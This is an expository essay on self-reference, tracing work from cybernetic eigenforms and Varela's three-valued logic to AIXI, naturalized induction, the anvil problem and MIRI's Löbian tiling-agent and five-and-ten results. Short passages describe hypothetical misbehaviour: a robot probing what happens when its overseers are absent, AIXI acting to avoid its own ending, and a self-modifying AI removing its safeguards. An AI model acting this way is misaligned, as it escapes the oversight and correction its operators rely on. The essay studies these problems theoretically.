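If an object is a token for one creature's behaviour, it seems to exist only for that creature. Von Foerster replied that objects become objective when one subject assumes that there is another like himself, who assumes the same in return. Their behaviours can then sustain each other, and he referred readers to the function f(x) = e^(cos x) as an illustration. Suppose two people respond to each other by this rule, so that if their present values are a and b, their next values are f(b) and f(a). One person applying f repeatedly to their own value, starting from 2.4452, would alternate between 2.4452 and 0.4643. But if a = 2.4452 and b = 0.4643, then f(b) = a and f(a) = b, so each person stays at the same value and the pair is at a fixed point.

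This helps with the mathematics but brings back the observer outside the system. Fields and colleagues note that only an outside theorist can see both agents and the loop between them. To each agent, the other is its environment. Von Foerster called Piaget's version of the loop an observer's account and let that observer choose what the variables stand for. His equations have no term for this observer, so they do not meet the demand he had made four years earlier.

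Stern describes a way to separate an object from the means of observing it without an outside view. In 1610 Galileo reported four moons around Jupiter, and the Jesuit astronomer Christopher Clavius objected that the telescope might be producing them. The mathematician Luca Valerio answered the next year that the same telescope, pointed at Jupiter in the same way, showed the four points in different positions on different evenings. Because an unchanged instrument could not by itself produce changing effects, Valerio could tell that something other than the telescope was changing, even though he had no theory of how the telescope worked.

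### Varela's third value

Varela took his notation from *Laws of Form*, a book that the English writer George Spencer-Brown published in 1969. It uses one symbol, a mark that separates an inside from an outside. If parentheses stand for the mark, there are two rules:

( )( ) =

(( )) = an empty space.

Two marks side by side reduce to one, and two nested marks cancel each other. If the mark stands for "true" and an empty space for "false", then (p) means "not p" and pq means "p or q". Robertson notes in *Some-Thing from No-Thing* that the resulting algebra is formally equivalent to Boolean algebra, the usual algebra of true and false. The notation is very compact, but it does not prove anything about true and false that Boolean algebra cannot. Some critics thought less of it, including Paul Cull and William Frank, who called the book the "Flaws of Form".

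Spencer-Brown also allowed an expression to contain itself, as in x = (x). This is the liar's equation, x = not-x. According to Robertson, Spencer-Brown thought this re-entry creates time, much as the first mark creates space. An expression that alternates between marked and unmarked from one moment to the next can satisfy the equation in a sense, just as a value alternates when 1 − x is applied repeatedly.

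In 1975 Varela showed that the calculus becomes inconsistent if it has only two values and expressions may contain themselves. He added a third value, □, that equals its own negation:

(□) = □.

He called □ the autonomous value, and it gives the liar's equation the solution x = □. Varela (1979), in *The Extended Calculus of Indications Interpreted as a Three-Valued Logic*, worked out the truth tables. "p or q" is true if either part is true, false if both are false, and autonomous otherwise. The same results follow from writing 1 for true, 0 for false and 1/2 for autonomous, with "not p" as 1 − p and "p or q" as the larger of the two numbers. So □ behaves just like 1/2, the fixed point of 1 − x.

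Varela recognized that Kleene had published identical truth tables in 1938. His contribution was to derive them from a general calculus of distinctions, whose axioms can prove any two expressions equal if they always have the same value. Adding the new value □ also meant giving up the law of ordinary logic that "p or not p" is always true, because the expression has the value □ when p does.

Besides the liar, the tables can solve any finite list of equations in which statements refer to themselves or each other through "not", "and" and "or". The procedure starts with every unknown at □ and calculates the right-hand sides repeatedly. An unknown may change from □ to true or false, but it then keeps that value, so the process must stop. The final values solve all the equations.

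This depends on the exact truth tables. Kauffman's *Knot Logic and Arborescent Links* (2025) relates the calculus to the three-valued logic of the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz, which has the same tables for "not" and "or" but a different one for "if". When p and q both have the middle value, "if p, then q" is true for Łukasiewicz but has the middle value for Varela. This difference affects the sentence "If this sentence is true, then it is not true." With Łukasiewicz's "if", the sentence comes out false if it is assumed to be true, and true if it is assumed to have either of the other values, so it has no consistent value. With Varela's "if", it has the middle value, □. In his 1979 paper, Varela cited the logician Moh Shaw-Kwei's proof that paradoxes return in Łukasiewicz's systems, and noted that the proof did not apply to tables like Kleene's.

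Varela himself raised the most telling objection. He introduced a connective that means "the value of p is v". Suppose p is the liar sentence and q is the sentence "p is autonomous". His truth table makes q autonomous too, but q is not about itself and seems simply true. He called this result "highly unpalatable" and took it as a sign that truth tables are a weak way to study self-reference. He hoped that the underlying calculus, which keeps self-containing expressions as well as their values, would do better.

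The living systems that Varela wanted to describe also differ greatly from □. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) distinguishes two accounts of how an organism refers to itself. It may hold a representation of itself, or its activities may maintain the organization that produces them, as when a cell makes the membrane that keeps its chemistry together. Varela used "autonomy" mainly for the latter. A truth table assigns the liar sentence a value, but it doesn't describe how a system maintains itself, and nothing in it corresponds to the possibility that a cell dies if its membrane fails.

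Work on such calculi continues in *The Q-Calculus* (2026), which develops a version with quaternions (numbers with four components) and cites earlier systems with four truth values.

### Löfgren on complete self-reproduction and self-description

Löfgren approached self-reference through set theory. Von Neumann's self-copying machine needs a supply of parts and a tape that describes everything except the tape. In 1968 Löfgren asked about an entity whose self-reproduction is complete, with no remainder of this kind. The simplest set that refers to itself completely is one whose only member is itself:

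Q = {Q}.

Most versions of set theory rule this out with an axiom called foundation. The remaining axioms can neither prove nor refute that such a set exists. Löfgren showed that complete self-reproduction is likewise independent of the usual logic and set theory, so a mathematician can add it as an axiom without creating a new contradiction.

This answers the charge that complete self-reproduction is logically absurd, but it has little bearing on biology. Adding the axiom assumes that the entity exists without showing how to build one. Von Neumann's design is incomplete in Löfgren's sense, and Pesavento ran a working version of it on a computer.

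In later papers, Löfgren argued that no language can fully describe itself. A language has descriptions, such as sentences or punched tapes, and an interpretation that determines what they mean. Löfgren held that a language always leaves some of that interpretation undescribed. Someone can describe the rest in a second language, but that language has the same limitation. He called this linguistic complementarity.

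The best-known case is a theorem that the Polish logician Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s. If a language with ordinary two-valued logic can refer to its own sentences and has a predicate that applies to exactly its true sentences, then someone can use that predicate to write "This sentence is not true", which leads to a contradiction. In 1975 the American philosopher Saul Kripke used Kleene's tables to construct languages that do contain their own truth predicate. That sentence has no truth value in these languages, but nobody can truly say so in the same language. Varela had a similar problem with q.

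Löfgren's limit still allows some forms of self-description. A machine can carry a full list of its parts, but the list's meaning depends on the machine that reads it. Kleene's theorem allows a program to obtain its whole code. The program may still be unable to work out what that code will eventually do, since no program can answer that question correctly for every program. Arithmetic can define truth for all of its own sentences up to any chosen level of complexity, but not for all of its sentences at once.

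### Kauffman's later work

Varela and Löfgren both added self-reference as an axiom. The American mathematician Louis Kauffman, who wrote a paper on the calculus with Varela in 1980, set out to construct self-reference rather than assume it. In *Mathematical Work of Francisco Varela*, he argues that the autonomy Varela postulated can arise within what he calls a reflexive domain.

Kauffman (2009), in *Reflexivity and Eigenform*, proved a fixed-point theorem for such domains. In a reflexive domain, every member can act on every member, including itself, and any rule for acting that someone can define in the domain's terms is itself a member. Let F be any member, and write xx for the result when x acts on itself. Now define a member G by the rule

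Gx = F(xx).

Because G can act on itself, x can be G, which gives

GG = F(GG).

So GG is a fixed point of F for any F. The proof needs no limit, unlike von Foerster's endless row of COORDs, and *Self-Reference, Biologic and the Structure of Reproduction* (2015) stresses this advantage. The proof uses G both as a rule and as the thing the rule acts on, just as Kleene's program uses q.

The theorem is compatible with the example of x + 1, though the two seem to conflict. If a reflexive domain contains the rule "add one", it also contains something that equals itself plus one, which cannot be an ordinary number. *Eigenforms and Quantum Physics* (2011) illustrates this with an empty box that has another box drawn around it, then another around that, and so on. Adding a box changes any finite nest but leaves an infinite one the same, so only the infinite nest is a fixed point. When a fixed point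 is missing, Kauffman therefore enlarges the domain, as Varela did when he added □ to true and false.

This is legitimate mathematics, but it makes the result less useful for explaining objects. A ball in an infant's hand has to correspond to a pressure that the hand can feel, and a fixed point in a larger domain may not. A reflexive domain also can contain only some of the functions from itself to itself. A set with two members has four such functions, and a set with three has 27. No finite set with more than one member has enough members to represent all its functions, and Georg Cantor's work shows that the same is true of infinite sets. A theorist therefore has to show that the loops of a real nervous system are among the functions that a reflexive domain can contain.

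Kauffman also took up two philosophical objections to the doctrine that observers create the worlds they perceive. In *On the Cybernetics of Fixed Points*, he grants that the doctrine looks like solipsism at first glance and, at second glance, like a tautology, since nobody else could have an observer's immediate impressions. He thinks von Foerster's fixed points begin to supply what the doctrine lacks. They give it definite content, because someone can check whether a given loop settles down and where. But they avoid solipsism only if something besides the observer helps determine the loop, as the ball and the sponge do.

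### Order and the language that describes it

In a lecture published in 1984, von Foerster returned to order and asked whether people discover it or invent it. This time he measured it with a Turing machine, by comparing the length of an arrangement of symbols with the length of the description the machine needs to print it. An arrangement is highly ordered if it is long and its description is short. For example, the numbers from 0 to 1,000,000 take up a lot of tape, but a description need only say that each number is the previous one plus one. An arrangement is disordered if its description has to be about as long as the arrangement itself. He proposed to measure complexity separately, by the number of steps the machine takes.

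He then gave his audience the digits

8, 5, 4, 9, 1, 7, 6, 3, 2, 0

and challenged the mathematicians to find a rule. The digits look random until someone writes them out in English: eight, five, four, nine, one, seven, six, three, two, zero. They are in alphabetical order. He also converted his seven-digit telephone number to binary, where it has 24 digits. Since the length of a description changes with the alphabet, and people choose their alphabets, von Foerster concluded that order and disorder are our inventions.

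This improves on his 1959 formula because the measure now depends explicitly on a choice the observer makes. But the conclusion is too strong, because choosing a language does not determine the length of the shortest description in it. Someone who uses the decimal system can still be surprised to find that a sequence has a short description.

The choice of language also has a limited effect. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff in the United States and Andrei Kolmogorov in the Soviet Union showed that, between any two languages capable of expressing every computation, the shortest descriptions of the same thing differ in length by at most a constant, which is the length of a program that translates one language into the other. If a translator in either direction takes 1,000 symbols, a sequence whose shortest description is 10,000 symbols long in one language has a shortest description of between 9,000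 and 11,000 symbols in the other. For a sequence of ten digits, the same 1,000 symbols can determine whether any description is shorter than the sequence itself. For example, to describe von Foerster's digits, a machine programmed only with numerals would first need a list of their English names, which is longer than the sequence.

An observer also cannot choose a language that makes every arrangement orderly. There are 2ⁿ arrangements of n binary digits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻⁹ binary descriptions that are at least ten digits shorter, so in any language fewer than one arrangement in 512 has such a description. An observer can choose a language that gives particular arrangements short descriptions, but this leaves fewer short descriptions for the others.

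After the lecture, the neuroscientist Karl Pribram said he agreed with it, but asked why, if he had invented the framework, things happened in his laboratory that surprised him. Von Foerster replied, "You are a very inventive character—you even invent your surprises." He added that people see new things when they stop insisting on explanations. That may be good advice for a scientist, but it does not answer Pribram's question. In the terms of von Foerster's own 1976 paper, Pribram can choose how to move but not S, which determines what he senses when he moves.

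## 2000 to 2015: AIXI and the problem of naturalized induction

In his 1984 lecture, von Foerster measured order by the length of a description. Twenty years earlier, Solomonoff had used description length to calculate probabilities, so that a reasoner could expect patterns with short descriptions to continue. In 2000 Marcus Hutter, a German computer scientist, combined Solomonoff's prediction method with a rule for choosing actions and called the result AIXI. No computer can run AIXI, which defines what an agent would do with unlimited computing power and no prior knowledge of its surroundings.

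Maturana and von Foerster had started from creatures that perceive and looked for equations afterwards, whereas alignment researchers came to the missing observer from an existing equation for ideal intelligence, Hutter's AIXI. They asked what would happen if a machine built on that equation was part of the world it was predicting. In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, Soares (2015) explains why his colleagues at MIRI cared about this. He argues that testing alone cannot justify much confidence in a machine smarter than its builders, so the builders also need an exact statement of the problem the machine has to solve. If Hutter's equation were a correct statement of that problem, the only remaining task would be to approximate AIXI.

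### The equation

In Solomonoff's version, the environment prints one bit per turn and the agent predicts the next. The environment can be any computer program. The agent starts by giving each program q a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. These starting weights are Solomonoff's prior. After each turn the agent discards the programs that printed the wrong bit and predicts with the rest. In 1978 Solomonoff proved that the predictions converge to the true probabilities in any computable environment. The proof assumes realizability, meaning that the true environment is among the hypotheses the agent considers.

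Hutter added actions and rewards. Demski and Garrabrant write the rule for the action at step k as

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q)),

where the last sum covers every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ. The symbols have these meanings:

- a, o and r are an action, an observation and a reward, and the subscript gives the step.
- m is the last step the agent cares about, called its horizon.
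- U is a universal machine, a computer that can run any program. It takes the program q and the list of actions, and prints observations and rewards.
- Σ(oₖrₖ) adds up the possible responses of the environment, and max(aₘ) assumes that the agent will choose its best action when it reaches step m.
- arg max(aₖ) picks the action with the highest total.

Suppose there are two buttons and only two programs fit everything AIXI has seen. In the first program, which is 2 bits long, the left button always gives a reward of 3 and the right button gives nothing. In the second, which is 3 bits long, the left button gives 3 and the right button gives 8. Their weights are 1/4 and 1/8, so the first is twice as probable. If AIXI has one press left, its expected reward is 3 for the left button and 8/3, or about 2.7, for the right, so it presses left.

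With two presses remaining, AIXI presses the right button. Starting with the left button would give a reward of 3 and reveal nothing, so AIXI would press left again, for a total of 6. Starting with the right button reveals which program is true. With probability 1/3 the reward is 8, and AIXI presses right again for a total of 16. With probability 2/3 the reward is 0, and AIXI switches to the left button for a total of 3. The expected total is 22/3, or about 7.3. AIXI therefore explores when it expects the information to add more reward than it gives up to get it, without a separate instruction to explore.

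### Where the equation leaves out the agent

The expression U(q, a₁…aₘ) separates the agent from its environment because the program q receives the actions as input and does not compute them. Even if q simulates a whole city, including a robot with AIXI's serial number, the arg max that produces the next action is outside the simulation, where nothing in q can slow it down or damage it. AIXI is therefore a dualistic agent, joined to its environment only as Ashby's rule for coupled machines allows.

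Computing power is a second way in which AIXI is separated from its environment. Evaluating the last sum requires determining which of infinitely many programs eventually print the right output, which no program can do in every case. AIXI is therefore uncomputable, while every environment q is a program. This means that AIXI's hypotheses exclude any world that contains AIXI, so realizability fails for any such world.

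AIXItl, Hutter's computable approximation of AIXI, has the same problem on a smaller scale. It is limited to programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per turn. With l = 10 and t = 1,000,000, there are 2,046 such programs, and running them all can take about two billion steps per turn. A program that simulated a world containing this machine would need at least as many steps, far more than the million allowed. As Soares points out, such a reasoner assigns zero probability to its own existence. Raising t does not help, because the machine's running time rises too.

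The obstacle here is computation time, not self-reference. By Kleene's theorem, AIXItl could have access to its own complete code, but it could not simulate that code and the rest of the world in a fraction of the time the code itself takes to run.

### The anvil problem

Suppose a robot running an approximation of AIXI is holding an anvil over its own computer. It may predict very accurately what its camera will show as the anvil falls, and even the readings from a sensor on its memory chips. But in all its hypotheses about later steps, its actions keep arriving from outside the modeled world, chosen as carefully as before. It has no hypothesis in which the computer chooses the actions and stops choosing them when it breaks. Researchers on LessWrong call this the anvil problem. Ashby's exploding mine raised a similar difficulty for the experimenter holding it.

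*The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) discusses this most fully, in a dialogue between Bensinger, who also speaks for Yudkowsky, and Xia, an invented defender of AIXI. Xia first suggests training the robot with pain. If the programmers lower its reward whenever it lifts the anvil, it will learn to leave anvils alone. This probably works for dangers the programmers know about and the robot can approach gradually. It works less well for a rescue robot on a cliff, which has to go near the edge and may get no warning before a fatal step. The robot also learns to predict the programmers rather than the danger. If it notices that punishments come only when a hand is near the button, it has a reason to find out what happens when nobody is there.

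Xia also suggests treating the horizon m as death, since AIXI ignores all rewards after it. But the programmers fix m in advance, and an anvil could destroy the robot before then. Xia further proposes deleting every hypothesis in which rewards continue after signs of imminent death. The programmers would then have to specify all such signs in terms of what the robot's camera can see.

A better reply is that AIXI can represent an end to its experience. *Responses to All Criticisms of AIXI*, an essay by the mathematician Cole Wyeth, points out that some programs print a finite series of observations and then run forever without printing anything more. AIXI's hypotheses already include these programs, and it can sometimes assign them high probability.

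AIXI still has little reason to associate that end with anvils. Suppose the shortest program that fits a robot's observations so far keeps printing scenes of the laboratory forever, and adding "stop when the anvil lands" takes 20 more bits. The second program has about one millionth the weight of the first, and nothing the robot sees before the anvil lands can change that ratio, since both programs predict the same scenes. Xia objects that a reasoner who sees 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 will expect 2 and then a string of zeros. *The Problem with AIXI* grants this, but replies that a robot's experiences before an accident rarely include such a countdown.

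Even if AIXI did expect to stop, its equation might not make it avoid stopping. A program that stops before step m drops out of the last sum and adds zero to an action's score. If rewards range from 0 to 1, zero is the least a program can add, so AIXI will try to survive. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, so that they range from −1 to 0, zero becomes the most a program can add, and the same agent might then try to destroy itself.

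One reader of Bensinger's post imagined an AIXI that runs on several machines in different places and shares data between them. When one machine breaks, the agent no longer sees or acts in that place, and it can learn to avoid this. That seems right for partial damage, because the rest of the system survives to record the loss, but the agent doesn't learn from it what happens when the last machine breaks. Another reader remarked that his children would have died from such mistakes if their parents had not watched them. Bensinger agreed that children are not born knowing about death, and said the question is whether AIXI would ever grow up.

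Wyeth thinks it might. He notes that people believed for thousands of years that mind and body were separate, and that evolution apparently kept them alive by means such as pain. He also proposes that AIXI compare its record of the actions it chose with the actions its body performed. If someone tampers with the robot and these differ, AIXI can learn that its surroundings affect how well its body carries out its choices. In *Anvil Problem*, Fox mentions this kind of repair as a possible practical solution. It depends on the robot surviving enough tampering to learn from it.

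### Predicting one's own actions

A more direct repair is for the agent to predict its own actions instead of treating them as free inputs. It would apply Solomonoff's prior to the whole sequence of actions, observations and rewards, as if one program produced all of it. Researchers had generally assumed that this would fail but had not proved it. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) investigated such an agent, which they call joint AIXI, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*.

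They tested it on about the simplest environment possible, in which the agent plays 0 or 1 at each step and gets that number as its reward. They proved that for some infinite sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's model assigns to the correct rewards up to step t goes to zero as t grows. For the ordinary AIXI model, this probability always stays above some fixed positive number.

The trouble is connected with the programs that stop printing, which make the model's probabilities for the next bit add up to less than 1. Wyeth and Hutter proved that scaling these probabilities up until they add to 1 restores learning in every deterministic computable environment. For example, if the model gives 0.6 to the correct bit and 0.01 to the wrong one, scaling raises 0.6 to about 0.98. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the result extends to environments that involve chance, but the question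 is open.

The negative result is limited because it assumes that an adversary picks the actions. Joint AIXI would pick its own and might never produce the sequence that defeats it, though nobody has shown whether it behaves well when it chooses for itself. Joint AIXI also treats its own actions as evidence about the world, since each action changes the weights of the hypotheses that predicted it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds a theory of cooperation on agents that reason this way. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues) had earlier defined a related agent that is uncertain about its own behaviour. Wyeth and Hutter favour a version of AIXI with reflective oracles, which brings the agent back within its own hypotheses.

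### An agent computed by its environment

Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) had already removed the boundary more thoroughly, in two steps. The first step put the agent's code and memory inside the environment, which could then read and rewrite both, but an outside computer with unlimited power still ran the code. This was enough to rule out a universally best agent, because for every agent there is an environment that detects its code, always gives it a reward of 0 and always gives every other agent a reward of 1.

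In the second step, the environment also runs the code. There are then no separate actions and observations, only the successive states of the agent's part of the world. If π₁ is the agent's initial program and πₜ is its state at time t, the value of a history is

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ(πₜ) ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)].

Here ρ is the probability that the environment produces the next state, u measures how good the history is, and γₜ is the weight given to time t. The best agent is the initial program π₁ of at most l bits that has the highest value.

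Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change by fixed rules. The designer chooses the starting state of a small square, and u is 1 as long as a certain pattern, the agent's "heart", survives. Moving patterns called gliders may come from outside and destroy it. Suppose one design keeps its heart for 20 steps on average and another for 50. The equation selects the second, even if nothing in that design represents the heart or the goal of protecting it. Once the grid starts running, the agent may drift out of its original square or merge with its surroundings.

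This agent can die, so the anvil problem does not arise. But somebody has to choose π₁ before the world starts, and the equation does not include that person. Orseau and Ring wrote that only the processes that define the initial program, such as the programmers, exercise genuine choice, and that programmers are part of the environment too. However, they did not extend the equation to cover that choice. Von Foerster's 1976 equations had a similar gap.

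Soares objected that the designer has to supply ρ, which must already contain the designer's beliefs about the universe. He wanted to know how an agent could form such beliefs from the inside. Orseau and Ring admitted that they lacked insight into ρ, and left self-reference to the search over programs, which would select an agent that handled it if that was useful. Their equation addresses a real problem for a designer, which is what it would be best to build, but it specifies very little about how the resulting agent should reason. Wyeth and Hutter doubt for a similar reason that it is a useful theory of intelligence. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, instead proposed agents that model themselves, partly so that they could judge the value of extra computing resources.

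### Naturalized induction

Bensinger's *Naturalized Induction* gives the remaining problem its name. The problem is to find a method of prediction that treats the reasoner, its data and its hypotheses as parts of the physical world that the hypotheses describe. Soares set out what a solution would need in the technical report that MIRI released on 22 January 2015. Solomonoff had specified which environments are possible, how to score predictions, and how much weight each environment gets. Soares found all three unclear for a reasoner inside its world. Most programs do not contain the reasoner, and nobody had defined exactly what it means for a program to contain one. Scoring is also difficult, because the reasoner might improve its score by making its surroundings more predictable.

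His example is a box of ten prizes. An agent can take one prize, or do a very long calculation to crack the box open and take all ten. If a thermometer in the box detects too much heat from the agent, the box destroys the prizes. AIXI's equation can't represent this game. One robot might open the box after doing the calculation, and another because someone told it the answer. Their actions are the same, so every program q gives them the same reward, although only the first overheats.

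A reader of Soares's forum post about the report suggested giving the agent a heat sensor, so that it would receive the information as an observation. A sensor can show that the agent is hot, but in the equation the heat would still have to depend on the agent's actions rather than on how much it computed. Wyeth finds the scenario far-fetched. The prizes are artificial, but the computer in the first section that heated a house had a milder form of the same problem.

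A reasoner inside its world also has to work out where it is. A bridging hypothesis links an agent's experiences to physical events in its world model. For example, an agent's world might be a ring of four cells, each containing 0 or 1. At each tick, every cell copies its left neighbour's previous value, so the pattern moves one place to the right. The agent's sensor is in one of the cells, and the agent hears a high or low tone at each tick. It knows the rule and the starting pattern, 1 0 0 0, but not which cell holds its sensor or whether a 1 sounds high or low. With four possible cells and two ways to match tones to values, there are eight bridging hypotheses.

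The agent first hears a low tone. If 1 sounds high, its sensor must be in cell 2, 3 or 4, and if 1 sounds low, it must be in cell 1. The second tone is also low. This rules out cell 2, which now contains the 1, and it rules out cell 1 with the other link, because that cell now contains a 0 and would sound high. The third tone is high, which leaves only cell 3 with 1 sounding high. The agent has found its sensor and can predict that the next high tone will come at tick 7. (A single cell could not do this reasoning, so the example leaves out where the agent's computing happens.)

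AIXI can do something similar, because one of its programs simulates the ring and prints the contents of cell 3. But AIXI has no separate hypothesis about the link, which *The Problem with AIXI* describes as a fixed rule that experience is whatever the program prints. If something destroys cell 3, the program can print zeros or stop, but it cannot distinguish between the ring continuing without the agent and everything ending.

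A world of one cell that never changes is very simple, yet it fits any series of tones if a separate bridging hypothesis lists which tone to hear at each tick. A sensible prior must therefore penalize complicated bridging hypotheses as well as complicated physics, and Bensinger lists the choice of such a prior as an open subproblem. Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism, the subject of AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), is a later attempt at the whole problem.

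The choice of prior can change what the agent should do. Suppose the ring starts as 1 0 1 0 and the agent hears high, low, high, low. Its sensor may be in cell 1 or 3 with 1 sounding high, or in cell 2 or 4 with 1 sounding low. These four hypotheses predict the same tones forever. Suppose also that an anvil is about to fall on cell 2 and the agent can divert it to cell 1. If "1 sounds high" is one bit shorter to write than "1 sounds low", cells 1 and 3 each have probability 1/3 and cells 2 and 4 each have probability 1/6, so the agent should leave the anvil alone. In a language where "1 sounds low" is one bit shorter, the probabilities are swapped and the agent should divert the anvil. The agent cannot learn which language was better from any tone it hears before the anvil lands.

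### How much the choice of machine matters

The universal machine U is the language in which AIXI measures program length, and Hutter's equation does not specify which machine to use. Von Foerster's measure of order also depended on the choice of language. For pure prediction, this choice has a limited effect. Solomonoff's theorem implies that the total expected squared error, summed over all time, is at most about 0.35 times the length in bits of the shortest program for the true environment. If a translator between two machines takes 1,000 bits, switching from one to the other raises this limit by at most about 350, which is negligible when averaged over an endless series of predictions.

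For an agent that acts, the effect can last forever. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter proved that some choices of universal machine make AIXI behave very badly, for example by always taking the same action. Suppose the left button gives a reward of 0.5 at every step and the right button gives 1. On a certain machine, the program for the true environment is 4 bits long, while a 1-bit program describes a world where the left button gives the same reward but pressing the right button even once makes all later rewards zero. The false program is eight times as probable as the true one, so the expected reward from the right button is only 1/9 per step. AIXI presses left, receives 0.5 as both programs predicted, learns nothing, and keeps pressing left for as long as it runs. On a machine that swaps the two program lengths, the expected reward from the right button is 8/9 per step, so AIXI presses it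 at once and learns which program is true.

An observer who only describes the world can therefore recover from starting with a poor language, while an agent may never collect the evidence it needs to do so. Wyeth argues that this is not a defect, because any general agent must start with some assumptions and may reasonably refuse a gamble that looks ruinous. He adds that a teacher can correct the agent by giving it a suitable history to learn from. In the example, the teacher would only have to press the right button once on the agent's behalf.

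## 2013 to 2016: agents that reason about themselves

Unlike AIXI, an agent that appears in its own world model has to reason about its own reasoning. Between 2013 and 2016, researchers at MIRI and their collaborators studied such agents. Agents that acted only on proofs had serious problems, and the two most successful constructions of the period used probabilities instead.

### Trusting a successor

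Suppose a program controls the valves in a chemical plant and opens a valve only after proving that this is safe. Its proofs use a formal system T, a fixed set of axioms and rules that includes ordinary arithmetic. The program can install a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same T. The successor will handle situations that the program has not worked out, so the program can't check its decisions one by one and needs a general argument:

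1. The successor opens a valve only if T proves that opening it is safe.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So any valve the successor opens is safe to open.

The second step looks harmless, since the program already relies on T for its own decisions. But a consistent T cannot prove it. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that, for any sentence P, if T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T proves P. With □P for "T proves P", Löb's theorem is

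□(□P → P) → □P.

T can therefore prove that "if T proves P, then P" only if it can also prove P itself. If T could prove this for every sentence, it would prove every sentence, including 0 = 1. For a single valve, T can prove the second step only if it can also prove that the valve is safe, and then the program could have opened the valve without a successor.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence S that refers to itself: "If T proves this sentence, then P." Suppose T proves S. Then T also proves that it proves S, because checking a proof is mechanical, and from these two facts it derives P. This argument can be formalized in T, so T proves "if T proves S, then T proves P". Now suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P". Combining the two gives "if T proves S, then P", which is S itself. So T proves S, and by the first argument it proves P.

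Löb was answering a question that Leon Henkin asked in 1952 about the sentence "This sentence is provable in T." It resembles "This sentence is true", except that Löb's theorem settles whether it is true. Because of how the sentence is constructed, T proves that if the sentence is provable in T, then it is true. By Löb's theorem, T therefore proves the sentence itself, which makes it true.

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied the theorem to self-modifying AI in 2013 and called the resulting difficulty the Löbian obstacle. According to the announcement of their paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, they refined the work at two MIRI workshops, the first with Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano. They called an agent "tiling" if it approves the construction of agents very similar to itself, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The concern is that an AI that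 can rewrite itself might remove its own safeguards.

The program can trust a successor that uses a weaker system. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the axioms that whatever T₀ proves is true, and form T₂ from T₁ and T₃ from T₂ in the same way. A program using T₃ can approve a successor using T₂, which can approve one using T₁, which can approve one using T₀, at which point the added axioms have run out. Each generation can also prove less than the one before, which defeats the purpose of building a better successor.

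Probabilistic reasoning may offer a better solution. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for it, but he did not use this to derive a result about trust. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketched proofs of several such results for agents that maximize expected utility. They asked when such an agent would strictly prefer to rewrite the part of itself that makes a later choice. An agent that chooses its responses to all possible situations at once never would, provided that only its outward behaviour affects the outcome, because it could have chosen the rewritten behaviour already. However, this agent does all its thinking in advance, so it never has to trust a later version of itself to think.

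A more realistic agent chooses one action at a time and knows only the rule by which it will choose later. Such an agent can have a good reason to rewrite itself. Suppose it has to choose between a red and a green button twice, and someone erases its memory of the first choice before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that its other press is red, pressing red is worth $4 on average and pressing green is worth $2. It therefore presses red both times and gets $5 instead of $10.

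Demski and colleagues assume that such failures of coordination don't occur. They also assume that the agent doesn't underestimate the value of its best later choice, even though it doesn't yet know what that choice will be. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. A program deciding whether to trust a faster successor usually lacks such knowledge, so the theorem leaves much of the original problem unsolved.

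Löb's theorem can also help agents that rely on proofs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Some of the same researchers studied programs that read each other's code and cooperate if and only if they can prove that the other will cooperate. Let P be "both programs cooperate". If P is provable in T, each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and P is true. T can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves P, and both programs cooperate.

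### Five dollars or ten

In the five-and-ten problem, the same reasoning leads an agent to a bad choice. The agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant describe the situation with two short programs, which can refer to each other by the method in Kleene's theorem. The universe U works as follows:

- If A outputs 10, output 10.
- If A outputs 5, output 5.

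The agent A works as follows:

- Spend a long time looking for proofs of sentences of the form "if A outputs 5, then U outputs x, and if A outputs 10, then U outputs y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10.
- If there is a proof with x greater than y, output 5.
- Otherwise, output 10.

The first program returns more for taking the ten, so the agent seems certain to take it. But let P be the sentence "if A outputs 5, then U outputs 5, and if A outputs 10, then U outputs 0."

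1. Suppose P is provable. The agent finds a proof, and because 5 is greater than 0, it outputs 5.
2. The universe then outputs 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The second half is also true, because in ordinary logic an "if" sentence is true whenever its first part is false, and the agent does not output 10.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's proof system can carry out steps 1 to 3, so it proves this.
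5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
6. The agent therefore finds a proof and takes the five dollars.

Because the agent stops searching after a fixed time, the argument needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Such a version exists and applies if the agent searches for long enough, so searching for longer makes the agent's choice worse.

Every sentence the agent proves here is true, but it mistakenly treats "if A outputs 10, then U outputs 0" as information about what would happen if it took the ten. That sentence is true only because the agent doesn't take the ten, and "if A outputs 10, then U outputs a million" is true for the same reason. The woman in MacKay's example is free to reject a prediction of what she will choose, but this agent's program makes it act on any suitable proof, including one that depends on how it will act.

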